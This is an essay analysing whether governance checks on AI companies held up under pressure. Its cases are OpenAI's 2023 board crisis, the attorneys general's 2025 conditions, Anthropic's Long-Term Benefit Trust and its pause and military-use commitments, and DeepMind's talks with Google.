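The directors lost control of the company within days. They had told Murati, by then the chief technology officer and their choice as interim chief executive, only the night before they fired Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty to him. By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. On Tuesday it agreed to take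 Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board.

In the crisis, the board could not enforce a decision that the staff and the main investor both opposed, even though it had acted within its legal powers. The crisis did not directly test a limit on development. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than concern about safety or the pace of development.

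### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had more success with OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the company's recapitalisation depended on both of them. It also needed Microsoft's consent. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have kept shares in the company but lost control of it. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

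On 28 October 2025 Jennings and Bonta said they would not oppose the new structure. OpenAI had made several commitments in return.

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
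- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

Kolter's access to meetings addresses the problem Toner and McCauley had. The committee's independence is less certain, because nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board in October 2025. The commitments require only two foundation directors who are not on the company's board, Kolter included, within a year. The committee can halt only a model's release, so OpenAI can still train a model the committee considers dangerous.

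Jennings and Bonta were in a much better position to refuse than OpenAI's board had been in 2023. They had almost nothing to lose by refusing, while OpenAI had to meet SoftBank's deadline. OpenAI's staff and investors could not replace them, because voters elect the attorneys general in both states. But a successor may have little interest in AI, or too few lawyers to supervise a company of OpenAI's size.

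### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to elect directors, but not a veto over products. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees, and its rules are designed to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees of this purpose trust hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect a growing number of directors as the company passes certain dates and fundraising milestones. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they also receive advance notice of board actions that could materially affect the business. This notice does not allow them to block those actions.

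So far the trustees have mainly made appointments. They elected Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, to Anthropic's board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. In January 2026 they chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). Because the trustees choose their own successors, Anthropic's managers cannot fill the Trust with allies. The trustees have not publicly opposed the managers, so outsiders don't know whether they would.

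Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in Longterm Wiki, an automatically compiled database, that majority was 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% afterward. The 75% rule came with an alternative route through votes of the founders and preferred stockholders. An automated database is a weak source for these figures, which describe the charter before Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

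Anthropic filed for that sale on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The filing creates five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). According to Wise (2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), a company owned by the seven founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the voting power. The Trust will still elect most of the directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

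Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. A similar coalition of a founder and the staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, though the employees there had to threaten to resign, while Anthropic's could vote. The founders' share probably also protects the Trust from outside investors, who could not assemble a large majority without the founders. The Trust is therefore more vulnerable to the people it is supposed to supervise than to outside investors.

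The directors appointed by the trustees would also face financial pressure. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times as much. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company expects to ask its shareholders for patience while it spends billions. Delaying a model would delay the revenue needed to pay for the computing.

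### DeepMind and Google

When DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sold the London laboratory to Google in 2014, they obtained promises that Google would set up an ethics board and would not put DeepMind's technology to military use. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported on a confidential agreement from the time of the sale that would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The magazine could not establish who sat on the board.

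DeepMind's founders then spent years asking Google for more independence. Among other ideas, they proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that Google executives would largely oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Google had little reason to agree. It owned all of DeepMind and paid for nearly everything it did. In 2019 the laboratory lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion of the laboratory's debts. The founders could leave, as Suleyman had by 2021, but they could not take the laboratory with them. They had much more bargaining power in 2014, when Facebook also wanted to buy the company.

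In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group. In February 2025 it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post presenting the new version. Google's 2014 promises might still be contractually binding, but the people who obtained them now work for Google or have left.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The remaining two cases, both involving Anthropic, show the difference between a company's own policy and a term in a customer contract. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Early versions defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

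This was a development limit in the strictest sense, but nobody outside Anthropic held a right under it. Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Trust, even without the Trust's consent. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a third version, which dropped the pause commitment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic now argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, because it would otherwise fall behind. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

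Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned some planned safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, including Security Level 4, a RAND standard for protecting models against hacking by leading states. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The policy also added duties, including regular risk reports, outside reviews and commitments that depend on what competitors do. *TIME* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

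These changes partly adjust the earlier commitments and partly weaken them. Published reports and outside reviews give people more information about the danger than a pause commitment did, but they cannot stop a training run. Only Anthropic can judge whether its new promise to delay has been triggered, and a company in a close race can always doubt that it is in the lead.

Anthropic's staff had encouraged people to expect a firmer commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a critic recalled more than a dozen occasions on which employees had described the policy as binding the company to the mast, like Ulysses. The critic could not sue over the change. Anthropic has since revised the policy several more times, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

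### Anthropic's refusal to the Defense Department

On the day Anthropic published the weaker policy, Dario Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Defense Department, and declined to give up a different limit. It barred the department from two uses of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but did not affect what Anthropic could build.

The history of the dispute comes mainly from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department had agreed to a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. Anthropic could not enforce the policy technically or see directly how the department used its models. The terms caused no trouble for about two years. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and, in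 July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans.

Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026. If Anthropic refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the military. He also warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence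 contractors from doing business with the company.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year. That month it had announced annualised revenue of $14 billion and said it had raised another $30 billion. The blacklisting threatened to cost far more. Anthropic estimated that it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 corporate customers contacted it with concerns about the designation.

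Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two statutes. The courts disagreed.

- In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it in public.
- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the department enough evidence that Claude might be unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its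 restrictions as a risk of this kind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can exclude Anthropic under the statute the Washington court considered, while Lin's ruling against the wider measures remains in effect.

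Neither court protected the limit itself. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government but accepted that the department could buy AI from any supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break, although Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo. The Washington ruling may discourage other suppliers from keeping such limits, because it lets the department treat an unresolved dispute over them as evidence that a supplier is a security risk.

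### Which guardians could refuse

| Limit or power | Who could refuse | Cost of refusing | Way round the guardian | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | The nonprofit's board | SoftBank's investment | Investors could withhold money | Abolished in 2025 |
| The board's power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive | The nonprofit's board | Most of the staff | Staff could move to Microsoft | The board reversed its decision within five days |
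| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | Two attorneys general | Almost nothing | None that OpenAI controlled | Still in place |
| The Trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors | The trustees | A conflict with the founders | Founders and employees can overrule them | In place, with no public dispute so far |
| DeepMind's independence | DeepMind's founders | Google's funding | Google owned the company | Google ended the talks in 2021 |
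| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Ground lost to competitors | Anthropic could amend it alone | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's ban on two military uses | Anthropic | Billions of dollars, by its own estimate | The department could buy elsewhere | Anthropic has kept it, and the lawsuits continue |

A legal right was not enough by itself. OpenAI's board had the clearest right of all in 2023, but its decision lasted only a few days. The attorneys general succeeded partly because they did not depend on anyone at OpenAI and the company needed their answer by a fixed date.

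Staff attitudes also mattered. OpenAI's employees turned against their board in 2023, whereas in 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. An AI company can replace its directors more easily than its researchers, so a guardian who wants to stop a project needs the researchers to accept the decision, or at least not resign over it.

Two limits survived strong pressure, but keeping them did the companies relatively little harm. Nonprofit control did not stop OpenAI from raising money or training models, and Anthropic at first stood to lose only military business, a small part of its sales, before the government widened the punishment. Keeping the pause commitment would have hurt Anthropic far more, because it could have stopped the company from training its next model while competitors carried on.

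The structural view predicts that companies will keep the limits that burden them little and drop the one that burdens them heavily, as happened here. Defenders of the design view can reply that no independent body ever had the power to enforce the burdensome limit. To separate the two explanations, a company would have to give an outsider, such as an attorney general or a trust that its founders cannot outvote, the right to halt its training runs. None of these three companies has done that.
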